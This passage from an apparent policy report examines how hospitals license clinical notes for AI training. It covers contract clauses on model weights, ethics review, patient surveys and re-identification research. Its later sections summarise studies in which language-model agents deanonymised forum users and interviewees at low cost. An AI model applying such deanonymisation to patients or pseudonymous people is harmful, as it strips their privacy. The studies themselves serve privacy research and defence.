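The table covers eight common clauses in a contract that does not mention models. A purpose clause limits what the recipient may do with the records. A field-of-use clause, which comes from licensing, limits the market in which the recipient may use or sell what it has licensed.

| Clause | What it controls in a dataset | What it controls in weights |
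|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The projects for which the recipient may use the records | Whether the developer may train at all. It does not clearly limit what anyone does with the model later |
| No re-identification | The recipient may not link records to names or contact patients | The developer may not extract patients' identities from its own model. Customers who prompt the model have promised nothing |
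| Subcontractors | Anyone who receives the records must accept the same terms | A cloud company that receives the records for training must accept the terms. A buyer of the weights need not, unless weights count as data |
| Audit | The hospital can check who has copies and what they do with them | Little, unless the hospital can also see training logs and a list of saved models |
| Return or destroy | Every copy of the records, including backups | Nothing, unless the contract also covers derivatives, as NIH's genomic agreement does |
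| Ownership of derivatives | Cleaned, labeled or merged versions of the records | Possibly the model, if "derivatives" is broad enough. Otherwise the developer will claim what it built |
| Field of use | The markets the records may serve, such as documentation but not insurance | The model's later uses, but only if the license extends to models and each new owner accepts it |
| Indemnity | Who pays if the records leak | Who pays if the model leaks or causes harm, if the wording extends to products. It does not change the model |

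In the hypothetical deal, selling the weights or fine-tuning them for insurers did not breach the purpose clause, "clinical documentation tools." A field-of-use clause that covered models would have given the hospital grounds to object.

To prevent the delayed referrals, the contract would need a ninth clause about the model's performance, because indemnity could only compensate someone after the harm. The clause could, for example, require a test of the model's recommendations across groups of patients before release, with the results going to the hospital.

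### Rewriting "return or destroy"

Suppose the invented hospital's clause was the usual one:

> At the end of the term, Developer shall destroy the Data and keep no copies.

A version that reaches the model has to be longer:

> At the end of the term, Developer shall destroy the Data and every Derived Model and keep no copies of either. "Derived Model" means any weights trained on the Data, including checkpoints, and any later model made by fine-tuning those weights or training on their outputs. Developer shall not give a Derived Model to anyone who has not first accepted this clause in a contract that Hospital can enforce. Within 30 days, Developer shall send Hospital a list of all Derived Models and of everyone who has held a copy, with an officer's signed statement that Developer and those holders have destroyed them.

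The definition includes checkpoints because developers save many of them during training, and any one may be nearly as good as the finished model. It includes models trained on outputs because a developer could otherwise have the old model write a million sample notes, train a new model on them, and delete the old one. The sentence about transfers covers the buyer. NIH's developer terms do something similar by requiring an outside partner to sign both a contract with the lead developer and an agreement with NIH.

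The new clause is much less demanding than it may seem, because the developer would lose only the fine-tuned versions and keep the general model it started from. If it had fine-tuned on notes from thirty hospitals and one of them left, it could repeat the fine-tuning with notes from the other twenty-nine, at a small fraction of what pretraining costs. The developer would delete the fine-tuned weights entirely, so no one would need to find the notes inside them.

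Requiring the developer to delete the model would still be commercially costly, because two hundred subscribing hospitals would have to switch to a replacement on the day the agreement ended. A developer would probably refuse, or pay the hospital less for the notes. As a compromise, the hospital could let the developer keep the model for documentation tools only and bind any buyer to the same limit. That would have prevented the insurance product, but any patient's note the model had memorized would remain in it.

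### What each side's lawyers ask for

Much of the published advice on these contracts comes from law firms that sell their services to the parties. Foley & Lardner, which openly writes for AI companies, advises them to replace vague phrases such as "improving services" with an explicit right to train, and to state whether the resulting model serves one client or all of them. If a company wants to keep data or models after the contract ends, the firm recommends negotiating an explicit right to do so, normally only for de-identified data. Without that right, a company must be ready to destroy the data and perhaps retrain its models from scratch.

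The same firm calls it a "common trap" for a vendor to claim that a trained model is no longer tied to the data behind it. It warns that courts and regulators may disagree if the model still reflects sensitive patient information. The firm's clients would benefit from that claim, so its warning carries more weight than it would from a hospital's lawyer.

In 2023, Foley & Lardner set out what hospitals and startups usually want from these agreements. Hospitals prefer non-exclusive deals, so that they can share the data with others. They want the data returned or destroyed at the end, with no further use of it. Startups want a perpetual, irrevocable license to de-identified data and the right to keep whatever they have derived from it. Hospitals also want notice if someone takes over the startup, and perhaps a right to end the contract. Startups resist strict versions of this because they could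 put off buyers. In the case of the invented hospital, the developer had already finished training, so a right to end the contract on a takeover would have helped only if it came with a destruction clause that covered the model's weights.

In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, Metnick and Rozier-Byrd ask how hospitals can share in the value that their data and their clinicians' expertise add to vendors' products. Both work at Sheppard, a law firm whose clients include health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to settle who owns the data and any "derivative datasets", and to obtain indemnities against model failure, data breaches and regulatory action. Their ownership advice covers only datasets, so a hospital that followed it could own every cleaned and labeled version of its notes and still have no claim to the model.

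McDermott's *Data Rights Between Health Systems and Affiliated Universities*, notes from a law firm's webinar, similarly describes de-identified data as a potentially valuable commercial asset and recommends that revenue-sharing deals settle its permitted uses. But sharing revenue can weaken a hospital's incentive to restrict how its data is used. If the hypothetical hospital had earned a percentage of all the model's revenue, it would have made money from the insurance product too. Patients take no part in this negotiation, though McDermott's speakers advised institutions to ask whether they should share data even when the law allows it.

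Foley Hoag's panel on licensing contracts, held with an industry alliance in February 2026, took a different view of deletion. According to its summary on Mondaq, "return or delete" clauses do not fit the way machine learning works, and the parties should plan as if they can never take back data or a model that has left a controlled environment. The panel also advised replacing "ownership" with separate rights to access the data, train on it, make derivatives and use the outputs, which is good advice for a hospital. The panel is right about deletion when a developer has published a model or given it to customers, but a developer can still delete weights that sit only on its own servers, as in the hypothetical deal before the sale. Companies that want to keep their models have an interest in blurring this difference.

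Hospitals and vendors also try to shift the cost of a failure to each other. Foley & Lardner tells vendors to make the hospital guarantee that it has all the patient authorizations the work requires. It notes that software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, which may be too little for a clinical product. In an earlier article, the firm mentions that startups offer free or cheap pilots in return for insights from the hospital's data. If a contract for such a pilot includes that cap, the hospital could claim almost nothing because it paid little or nothing in fees.

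### Who can detect a breach, and who can sue

The hospital can sue the developer for breaking the contract they signed, but it first has to discover the breach. That is difficult because the developer trains on its own machines, and an outsider cannot tell from a finished product whose notes went into it. UW Medicine's audit clause covers the recipient's "access or use of the Data", which an auditor could interpret to include training logs while the agreement is in force. NIH requires its repositories to be able to log every download, with the user's name, institution and study, and the logs are kept for 30 months. Those logs could show that a researcher downloaded ten thousand genomes, but not that she trained a model on them and took it to her next job.

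Institutions therefore rely on recipients to report themselves. NIH requires notice of a violation within 24 hours of its discovery and a detailed written report three business days later. These deadlines work for accidents, such as a lost laptop or a misdirected email. A company that keeps a model on purpose, or believes its contract does not cover models, is unlikely to report itself.

A hospital that discovers a breach must still decide what to ask for. Contract damages usually compensate for a loss, and the hospital in the invented example would find it hard to name one, because no notes leaked and the insurance product took no business from it. A court order to stop using the model would be more useful. NIH has seen the same problem, and both its 2025 standard terms and its 2026 developer terms reserve the right to seek such an order. The genomic agreement, which now covers weights,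 mentions only ending the agreement and cutting off access. That is a serious threat to a university that depends on NIH data for dozens of projects, but it would matter much less to a startup that has finished training.

HHS can penalize hospitals and business associates, and a vendor that trained on identifiable notes without permission would be at real risk of a penalty. HHS cannot penalize a company that received only de-identified notes.

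Patients have the least recourse because they are not parties to the agreement. HIPAA does not give them a right to sue, and the courts dismissed a patient's case over the University of Chicago's agreement with Google. A patient who learned that a developer had broken its promise to the hospital could ask the hospital to enforce the contract, but the hospital could decline.

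## Ethics review, and what patients and reviewers say when asked

Ethics review is meant to protect patients, who are not party to the contract. In the hypothetical deal, the hospital's ethics committee reviewed the developer's plan, though US federal rules probably didn't require it to.

### How a training project avoids full review

Federal departments share one set of rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A developer that trains a model with its own money may therefore fall outside it, as may a bank that trains on its customers' letters. Some hospitals apply the rule to all their research anyway.

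For projects that fall under the rule, HHS recommends asking, in order, whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt.

Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A developer can argue that its work isn't research because it is building a product and will keep whatever it learns to itself. A hospital that trains a model to improve its own discharge process has a similar argument under HIPAA. In the definitions reproduced in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, from the law firm Bricker, "health care operations" include quality improvement as long as generalizable knowledge is not the main purpose.

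SACHRP, the committee that advised the US health secretary on research protections, accepted the product argument only in part. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), it agreed that training is not research if the algorithm will only ever be applied to its original dataset. If the developer wants to use the tool on other patients, the committee saw no difference from developing a diagnostic test and wanted the same oversight. By that standard, building the hypothetical model was research, because it serves two hundred other hospitals. But SACHRP could only advise, so a developer's lawyers were free to disagree.

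Most projects on hospital records probably fall outside the rule at the second question, which is whether they involve human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies through direct contact, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. The rule lists medical records as an example of private information, but a record is identifiable only if the researcher can readily find out whose it is or if the person's identity is attached to it. Research on de-identified notes or the records of dead people therefore involves no human subjects.

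Research on coded records can also fall outside HHS's definition of human subjects research. Under its guidance, it is enough for the hospital and the researchers to agree that the hospital will never release the key while the patients are alive, and no review board has to approve that agreement. Supplying the records does not count as conducting research, but if the people who supply them also help analyze the results or write the paper, HHS treats that work as human subjects research. This could easily happen when a hospital contributes expertise as well as data to a partnership.

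A project can also come under the federal human-subjects rules partway through. If a researcher working with coded records unexpectedly learns who a patient is, HHS considers the research to involve human subjects from then on, and the project needs review unless it is exempt. By the same logic, an engineer on a federally funded project who recognizes a patient in a model's output should go to a review board.

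The third question matters for projects that start from identifiable notes. The rule exempts secondary research if the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the patients, and promises not to contact or re-identify them. A hospital researcher may read a million identifiable notes, save a version without the identifying details and train on that. Another exemption covers the use of identifiable health information that HIPAA already regulates as research or health care operations. For research, HIPAA separately requires either the patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board or privacy board.

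If no exemption applies, the project needs review, but often by one person. Under the expedited procedure, the board's chair or an experienced member can approve minimal-risk research in listed categories. The board can also waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- it could not practicably be done without the waiver;
- it could not practicably be done without identifiable records, if it uses them;
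- the waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare; and
- the patients will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

Asking a million patients for consent is rarely practicable. Minimal risk means no more than the risk of daily life. SACHRP expected most AI projects to meet this standard because the collection of personal data has become part of daily life. The standard therefore loosens as companies collect more data.

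The rule on waivers also gives hospitals a reason not to ask patients for broad consent to future research on their identifiable records. If a patient refuses, no board may waive her consent, but a board may waive it if the hospital never asked her.

Once a federally regulated study reaches data analysis, the board normally doesn't need to review it again. So even if the invented project had gone through full review, nobody would have had to reopen that review when the developer sold the weights.

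### What ethics statements record

Journals ask researchers to explain how their study met ethical requirements, and these statements show how the rules are applied. Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, trained a model to predict kidney injury up to 24 hours ahead. They used 51,833 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and from eICU, a similar collection that covers 208 American hospitals. A review board had approved the collection and sharing of those records, which met the Safe Harbor standard. Because they used only de-identified data, the researchers concluded that their work was not human-subject research and did not require consent. Their statement mentions no review of the model itself.

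*Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tablet-based test for cognitive impairment that recommends next steps to the doctor. Linus Health, an American company, sells the test. Five neurologists rated its recommendations for 21 patients, drawn from 912 reports that clinics had generated in routine care. Advarra, an outside review organization, found the study exempt. The clinics had authorized Linus Health to use de-identified patient data for "product improvement and evaluation", and the paper's statement does not mention anyone asking the patients. The study did not train a product, but "product improvement" is broad enough to cover training.

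A third statement contains the best practical argument against asking for consent. Williams, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay*, studied the records of 2,274 heart failure patients in Arkansas without using AI, and their review board waived consent. The researchers argue that the main risk to the patients was a loss of confidentiality, and that asking for consent would have increased it because they would have needed the names of patients and staff, which they otherwise never saw. That is a good reason not to give researchers a contact list, but a hospital already has its patients' names and could write to them itself.

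### Britain's separate check on confidentiality

The NHS, the UK's public health service, makes a similar exception. Researchers generally do not need approval from its research ethics committees to reuse information from routine care if they cannot identify the patients.

In England and Wales, a second body, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, reviews applications for legal support to use confidential patient information without consent. It advises the Health Research Authority on research and the health secretary on other uses. Applicants must show a medical purpose in the public interest and explain why they can neither ask for consent nor use de-identified data.

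A company cannot avoid the group, as it could avoid review in the United States, by calling its project product development or by using private money, because the group covers uses other than research, whoever funds them. The insurance product in the invented deal would probably not count as a medical purpose. However, the group oversees only identifiable data. If the hospital's own staff removed identifying details from the notes before sending them out, the developer would not need to apply, but if the developer's staff removed them, they would see confidential records and would need a legal basis for that.

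Data access committees can oversee uses of de-identified records that ethics review doesn't cover. They decide who may use an existing collection and can set conditions whether or not the law counts the records as identifiable. NIH's committees, for example, check that a proposed use matches the limits attached to the data, which usually reflect what participants agreed to. A committee's authority depends on how each approval defines its purpose. This was disputed when researchers trained the Foresight model on NHS records under an approval for Covid-19 research. A committee also governs only its own collection. The invented hospital licensed its notes directly, so no committee was involved.

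### Who gets the data matters more to patients than names

American law places fewer restrictions on a record once its identifiers are removed, regardless of who receives it. Surveys suggest that the public cares more about who receives a record than about whether it has identifiers.

The newest studies are small surveys of patients. *Patient trust and readiness for digital health-enabled precision care after heart transplantation*, published in August 2026, surveyed 93 transplant patients. Of these, 77% supported the use of their data for clinical research, and 61% were more comfortable sharing it with healthcare professionals than with private companies. *Patient Perceptions and Acceptance of Blockchain-Based Health Data Sharing in Oncology*, published in June 2026, surveyed 110 cancer patients. While 79% were comfortable sharing data with health professionals, 52% trusted hospitals, 15.5%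 trusted the pharmaceutical industry and 10% trusted the government.

In a King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults on March 24–30, 2026, 41% of men and 24% of women were comfortable with their NHS data being used to train AI if the data could identify them. If it could not, the figures were eight percentage points higher, at 49% and 32%, but two-thirds of women were still not comfortable.

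Changing the recipient makes a much bigger difference. *Sharing health data for research purposes* surveyed 1,308 adults in Germany by telephone in June 2022. Of these, 91% would give German universities access to anonymized health data, 50.5% would give the same access to universities worldwide, and about 30% to pharmaceutical companies. In *Determinants of Continuous Smartwatch Use and Data-Sharing Preferences*, 62% of 169 smartwatch users were comfortable sharing anonymized data with national health authorities, and 23% with private companies.

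The cancer patients seem to contradict this, since 84% said guaranteed anonymity and encryption would make them more willing to share. But no hospital can honestly give that guarantee, and asking people whether a safeguard would help encourages them to say yes. The King's College London comparison is the better guide to how much de-identification changes people's minds.

Not everyone objects to company involvement either. Understanding Patient Data, a British organization that studies attitudes to health data, reports that 94% of people would share data for NHS research, 85% for academic research and 68% for research by pharmaceutical or medical technology companies. In South Korea, 73% would provide their medical records to third parties for future health AI, according to *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration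 Approval*, 982 American adults were almost as comfortable with private companies developing an AI tool (average score 2.34) as with hospitals doing so (2.45). But that question was about who builds the tool, and people may respond differently to a request for their records.

People also appear to accept profit if patients get something in return. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises England's health and care system on confidential data, commissioned a poll of more than 2,220 people. Around seven in ten approved of partnerships that brought benefits such as better care or cheaper access to new technology, and around half thought it fair for the partner university or company to profit.

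### What the surveys cannot show

The same public can give very different answers to similar questions. The Independent reported that in a Health Foundation poll of 7,200 people, 75% supported sharing some of their health data to help AI use in the NHS, far above the percentage who told King's College London they were comfortable. The Health Foundation poll asked about only some data, and it is easier to support a cause than to be comfortable with it. In Germany, *Health data sharing in Germany* found that only 43% would share data with public research institutions, less than half the percentage who chose German universities in the telephone survey. The telephone survey specified anonymized data and had people pick acceptable recipients from a list, while the other survey let them be undecided.

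Recruitment affects the answers too. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* reports an online survey of 61 people by researchers who wanted to predict strokes from hospital data. They recruited respondents through their study's website and the local NHS trust's social media, and asked, among other things, whether respondents believed the study's aims were important. People who follow their hospital online are likely to approve when asked such a question.

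In a 2019 study at two Californian hospitals, researchers randomly gave 1,246 patients one of four versions of a survey about sharing their records. CancerNetwork reports that the form's design and the researchers' affiliation may have influenced the patients' choices. *Most patients are open to sharing medical data for research purposes* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 67% would share their whole record with researchers at their own institution.

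People's behavior also differs from their stated preferences. Among the heart transplant patients, 68% wanted to choose which data to share and with whom, but only 30% always read privacy policies. In England, where patients can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, only about one in twenty has done so. The rest may approve, or many may never have heard of the opt-out and so never made a choice. Neither polls nor opt-out rates can settle which explanation is right.

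Questions about "sharing data" also leave out what happens to the model, so respondents may picture a file that somebody can delete. Of the transplant patients, 74% felt safer if they could revoke consent at any time, but a hospital cannot offer that for model weights a developer has already sold. It is also unclear whether patients would object to the same things if they knew more. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tells them when it uses AI in their care. That question concerns their own treatment, and people may care less about being told that their old notes helped to train a product.

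### What reviewers say about their own competence

Reviewers' own organizations have acknowledged a lack of guidance on AI. PRIM&R, a professional association for people who oversee research ethics, joined more than a dozen institutions in a working group formed because of a "gap" in guidance for review boards on AI and big data. SACHRP admitted in its *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it could not agree on a concise background description of the technology. An ordinary hospital board is unlikely to be better prepared than these specialists in research ethics, but their statements do not show how many board members feel able to judge a training project.

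The Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. It does not require a member who understands machine learning. A board may invite outside experts, but they cannot vote.

The University of Washington has used that option, without any change in federal rules. Since August 29, 2025, it has interpreted "human subject" more broadly for AI research that its medical school leads using UW Medicine patients or data, so some studies of de-identified records now need review. Researchers must submit a plan for dealing with the AI's risks, including bias. The board reviews one stage of development at a time and generally consults AI specialists once a project moves from exploring data to validating a model. If researchers ask for consent, the form must explain the limits on removing a person's data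 from a model.

### Should review extend to groups and later uses?

The case for a wider review starts with an imbalance in the Common Rule. A board weighing a project counts the importance of the knowledge society may gain, but it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Better documentation at two hundred hospitals would count in favor of the hypothetical project. SACHRP thought most boards would read the instruction as excluding harm to groups, so delayed referrals for patients who speak little English would probably not count against it. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

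SACHRP also argued that individual consent cannot solve a problem that affects groups. It cited genetic research at Arizona State University on samples from the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, as evidence that a community can have its own concerns about research. Tribes can adapt the Common Rule for their members because they are sovereign, but patients with limited English have no comparable body to speak for them.

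One objection to wider review, noted in Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, is that later applications of research are outside a review board's authority. Another is that wider review would slow useful work without adding expertise. The kidney model could warn doctors of an injury that they often recognize late, and a board that did not understand the model might delay it for months and improve nothing. The University of Washington's approach also adds paperwork, since researchers must submit a new application or an amendment for each stage. SACHRP itself accepted some of these objections. It called the current approach "not necessarily wrong", and warned that leaving group harms to individual institutions would produce a patchwork of protections. It wanted federal action on harms that extend beyond any one institution.

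That is unlikely to come soon. The Common Rule requires federal departments to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and in 2022 SACHRP said the review was overdue. HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the department also dismissed Molly Klote, the director of its research protection office, six months after she took the post. She had just arranged funding for a staff member to study problems with the rule.

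For now, any wider review depends on institutions, and it would help with some harms more than others. A board could have caught the delayed referrals by asking the developer to compare the model's recommendations for patients with and without good English. One invited statistician could judge the result. Hourani and colleagues ran comparable checks by age, sex and race, although their ethics statement records no such requirement. The insurance product did not exist when the hypothetical hospital's committee met, so no board could have reviewed it then, and the company that built it two years later had no reason to ask for a review.

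## Experiments that re-identify people in de-identified records

HIPAA and the Common Rule relax their requirements for de-identified records on the assumption that hardly anyone could work out whose records they are. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1990s, first on tables and more recently on free text.

### Joining a record to a name

Most of these studies use linkage, which means joining a de-identified record to a second source that contains names by matching details that appear in both. In the best-known case, a Massachusetts agency had released insurance claims for 135,000 patients without their names. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and matched it to the claims by birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, which let her find the hospital record of William Weld, the state's governor. Barth-Jones (2012) writes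 in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the case had a profound impact on HIPAA's de-identification provisions.

Safe Harbor now removes the full birth date and the five-digit ZIP code but leaves the diagnoses. Suppose a hospital serves an area of 500,000 people and releases each patient's birth year, sex and diagnoses. About 80 birth years and two sexes make 160 groups of roughly 3,100 people, so birth year and sex alone single out almost nobody. But suppose one patient has three diagnoses that each affect 1% of people. If having one does not change the chance of having the others, one person in a million has all three. The expected number of other people in the patient's group with all three is then 0.003, so the record is almost surely unique in the area.

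Real diagnoses are often not independent; for example, diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease tend to occur together. If 30% of people with the first diagnosis also had the second, and 30% of those had the third, about three others in the group would match, and an attacker would have to guess among four people. But most hospital records contain more than three facts, and a few more facts would usually make the patient unique again.

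Even then, the attacker has only a unique record and still needs a source that links the same details to a name. Voter lists do not include diagnoses, but an insurer's files do, and a colleague or neighbor may know two or three of a person's diagnoses.

### Safe Harbor against the limited data set

In *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, Benitez and Malin (2010) used the US census to estimate how many people in each state would be unique under two of HIPAA's standards. For Safe Harbor, they assumed that a record kept birth year, sex and race, and estimated that 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's population was unique. For a limited data set, they added county and full birth date, and the range rose to 10–60%.

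Those figures assume an attacker who has the name and details of everyone in the state. Benitez and Malin then surveyed what each state's voter list contained and what it cost. In Ohio, 18.7% of people were unique in a limited data set, but the state's voter list gave only county and year of birth, so an attacker who relied on it could single out only 0.002%. The Texas list had every field in the limited data set, so it did not restrict an attacker in this way. Virginia's list was free, and an attacker with limited data sets on the whole state could have expected to name about 3.2 million people. With data de-identified under Safe Harbor, an attacker in West Virginia would have had to pay $17,000 to name one person.

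The recipient's promise not to identify anyone therefore matters far more for a limited data set. The reassuring Safe Harbor result, like the estimates HHS cites, covers only demographic columns, not diagnoses or notes.

### Four card payments

Financial records have few demographic details but many events. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in one country. The data had no names or account numbers. They drew a few purchases at random from each customer's record and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. Four purchases, each known only by shop and day, singled out 90% of customers. Knowing the rough price as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average. Women and people with high incomes were somewhat easier to single out.

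The researchers then blurred the data by merging shops into groups of 350, replacing days with 15-day windows and putting prices into broad bands. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten singled out more than 80%.

None of this identified anyone by name, and Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, objected to the word "reidentified". The 1.1 million customers were probably only part of the country's population, so a customer who was unique in the data might have matched someone outside it. An attacker would also need another source that included names. They thought the blurring was naive because it treated each column separately and used ranges fixed in advance.

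Sánchez and colleagues could not get the card data, so they made their case with the records of nearly four million patients discharged from Californian hospitals in 2009. The state had already masked rare values to meet Safe Harbor, and the team's *Supplementary Materials* (2015) explain how they filled the gaps with plausible values to recreate the original risk. An attacker who knew all nine background details, such as age, ZIP code, hospital and length of stay, could single out 75% of patients. The team then grouped similar records to reach k-anonymity with k equal to 2, as in the HHS example. This left no patient unique and lost less detail than the safest version of the simple blurring.

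They are right that being unique is not the same as being named. Their remedy works for a table with nine background columns, but a card customer may have a hundred purchases, and everyone in a group would have to share all of them. A developer building a fraud detector needs the exact sequence of shops and days, which grouping destroys. The named data needed for a match may also be easier to get than they suggest. A retailer with a loyalty program knows who bought what in its own shops on which day, so a developer that works for both the bank and the retailer would have both sets of records.

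### Does it help that the data covers only some people?

Hospitals sometimes argue that because their records cover only part of the population, nobody can be sure that a match is the right person. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculates how much doubt partial coverage creates.

If p is the probability that a random person has exactly the details in a record, the chance that the record is unique among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. In the example with three independent diagnoses, p is one in 160 million and n is 500,000, so the chance is 99.7%. In real data p is unknown, so Rocher and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each detail is and which details go together. The model therefore does not assume that the details are independent. They checked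 it on 210 populations built from census and survey data, where they could count which records were unique. In US data, with the model trained on only 1% of the people, about 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not.

Weld had an estimated 58% chance of being the only person with his birth date, sex and ZIP code. The estimated chance that Sweeney had matched him correctly was higher, at 77%, because she could have picked the right record even if someone else shared those details. It would have been 99.8% if the claims had also recorded that he had five children.

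The study is best known for its estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. That figure applies when an attacker knows all 15 attributes about the target and the dataset contains them all, and Safe Harbor would remove or coarsen some of the most useful ones. The study does refute the argument that incomplete data protects patients by leaving matches in doubt. Even if a hospital releases only one record in a hundred, it can't count on that doubt to protect a patient whose record is detailed.

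### How often attackers succeed

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, counted only attacks that had re-identified people, and found 14 in the literature up to October 2010. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, and 34% in attacks on health data. Most of the datasets would have failed any recognized de-identification standard. When the internet company AOL published its users' searches, for instance, it replaced their names with codes but left the searches as typed, and reporters identified a woman who had searched for her own name and town.

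Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data de-identified to a recognized standard, and only one of those involved health data. HHS commissioned that attack to test Safe Harbor, and the researchers correctly matched 2 of 15,000 records (0.013%). At that rate, an attacker would re-identify about 130 of the hypothetical hospital's million patients.

This is the best evidence in favor of Safe Harbor, but it is one study. El Emam and colleagues add that failed attacks may go unpublished because they are dull, and successful ones because they are embarrassing or illegal. They repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry, and who would have had no reason to write a paper about it. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, reports a less favorable result from a later field study, in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a dataset that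 met Safe Harbor.

Both results can be true because two datasets can pass Safe Harbor and still carry very different risks, depending on what else they contain. HHS considered setting a maximum probability of identification, such as 0.01, when it wrote the rule, but decided this would be premature, according to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision*. Some organizations have since used Safe Harbor as their benchmark for acceptable risk. The sponsor of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to build prediction models from insurance claims, wanted its data to be no riskier than a Safe Harbor release, as *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes.

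### Language models as investigators

The classic re-identification attacks relied on columns that appeared in two datasets. Text has no columns, so a person had to read it, guess what the writer was like and look for someone who matched. The effort this took protected most people who wrote online under a false name, but language models have greatly reduced it.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. Software removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying it on every patient of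 the invented hospital would cost between $1 million and $4 million.

A second test was closer to a real data release. Anthropic, an AI company, had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of these interviews, in which the scientists discussed their past research. It appears to have identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

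They also built a system that compared 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 forum accounts. When they tuned it so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matching accounts, whereas an older method that compares listed attributes found 0.1%. The share of matches it found fell gradually as the number of candidates grew. With 90% of its answers right, the system found 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The researchers project about 45% among a million.

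People who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to hide, so these success rates are probably too high for people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should carry over better. Patients are also harder to match than scientists, because most patients' illnesses are nowhere online, while a scientist's projects are in published papers.

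The amount of text also matters. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the system linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. By analogy, a patient with one emergency visit is probably much harder to re-identify than one with ten years of notes, but a developer would learn the most from the patient with the longer record.

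### Clinical notes

De-identification software sometimes misses identifying information. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a neural network trained on a standard set of annotated notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital should therefore test software on its own notes before using it, even if the published scores are excellent. These tests can also miss identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) reports that a language model found identifiers absent from the answer keys researchers use to score such software.

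In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what patient notes still reveal after identifiers are successfully removed. They argue that Safe Harbor suits tables but ignores the links between a person's identity and the other details in a note. Censinet, a health technology vendor, reports that the study's models predicted six attributes, including sex, neighborhood and type of insurance, from 222,949 de-identified notes on 170,283 patients.

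Predicting a patient's neighborhood partly restores the location that Safe Harbor removes, though it doesn't name the patient. In the area of 500,000 people, placing a patient in a neighborhood of 20,000 would cut the number of people who share the patient's sex and birth year from 3,100 to about 125, before the attacker used any diagnoses.

Other tests give mixed results. Lermen and colleagues describe work by Xin and colleagues on medical records and chatbot conversations, in which commercial software removed the identifiers but an attacker with some outside information could still infer sensitive details. They also describe a study in which even the best language models struggled to name the people in court decisions, although the same models did well on Wikipedia biographies. Court decisions, like clinical notes, are dense with facts, so detail alone does not always make a person identifiable.

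*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that neural networks can tell from the images alone whether two chest X-rays taken years apart show the same patient. A developer with scans from two hospitals could in principle link a patient's records across them, even if neither set includes names.

A hospital could run such an attack itself before releasing any records. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model collects clues from each case summary, ranks possible patients, and produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has three names, the hospital holds the document back or removes more details from it. Ontario's privacy regulator has suggested a threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven, for this kind of decision. The beekeeper's note would presumably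 fail, and a note about a routine hip replacement might pass. The guarantee holds only against an attacker with the same clues and the same list of candidates, so the hospital has to guess what its partner knows.

### Who would do it in a partnership

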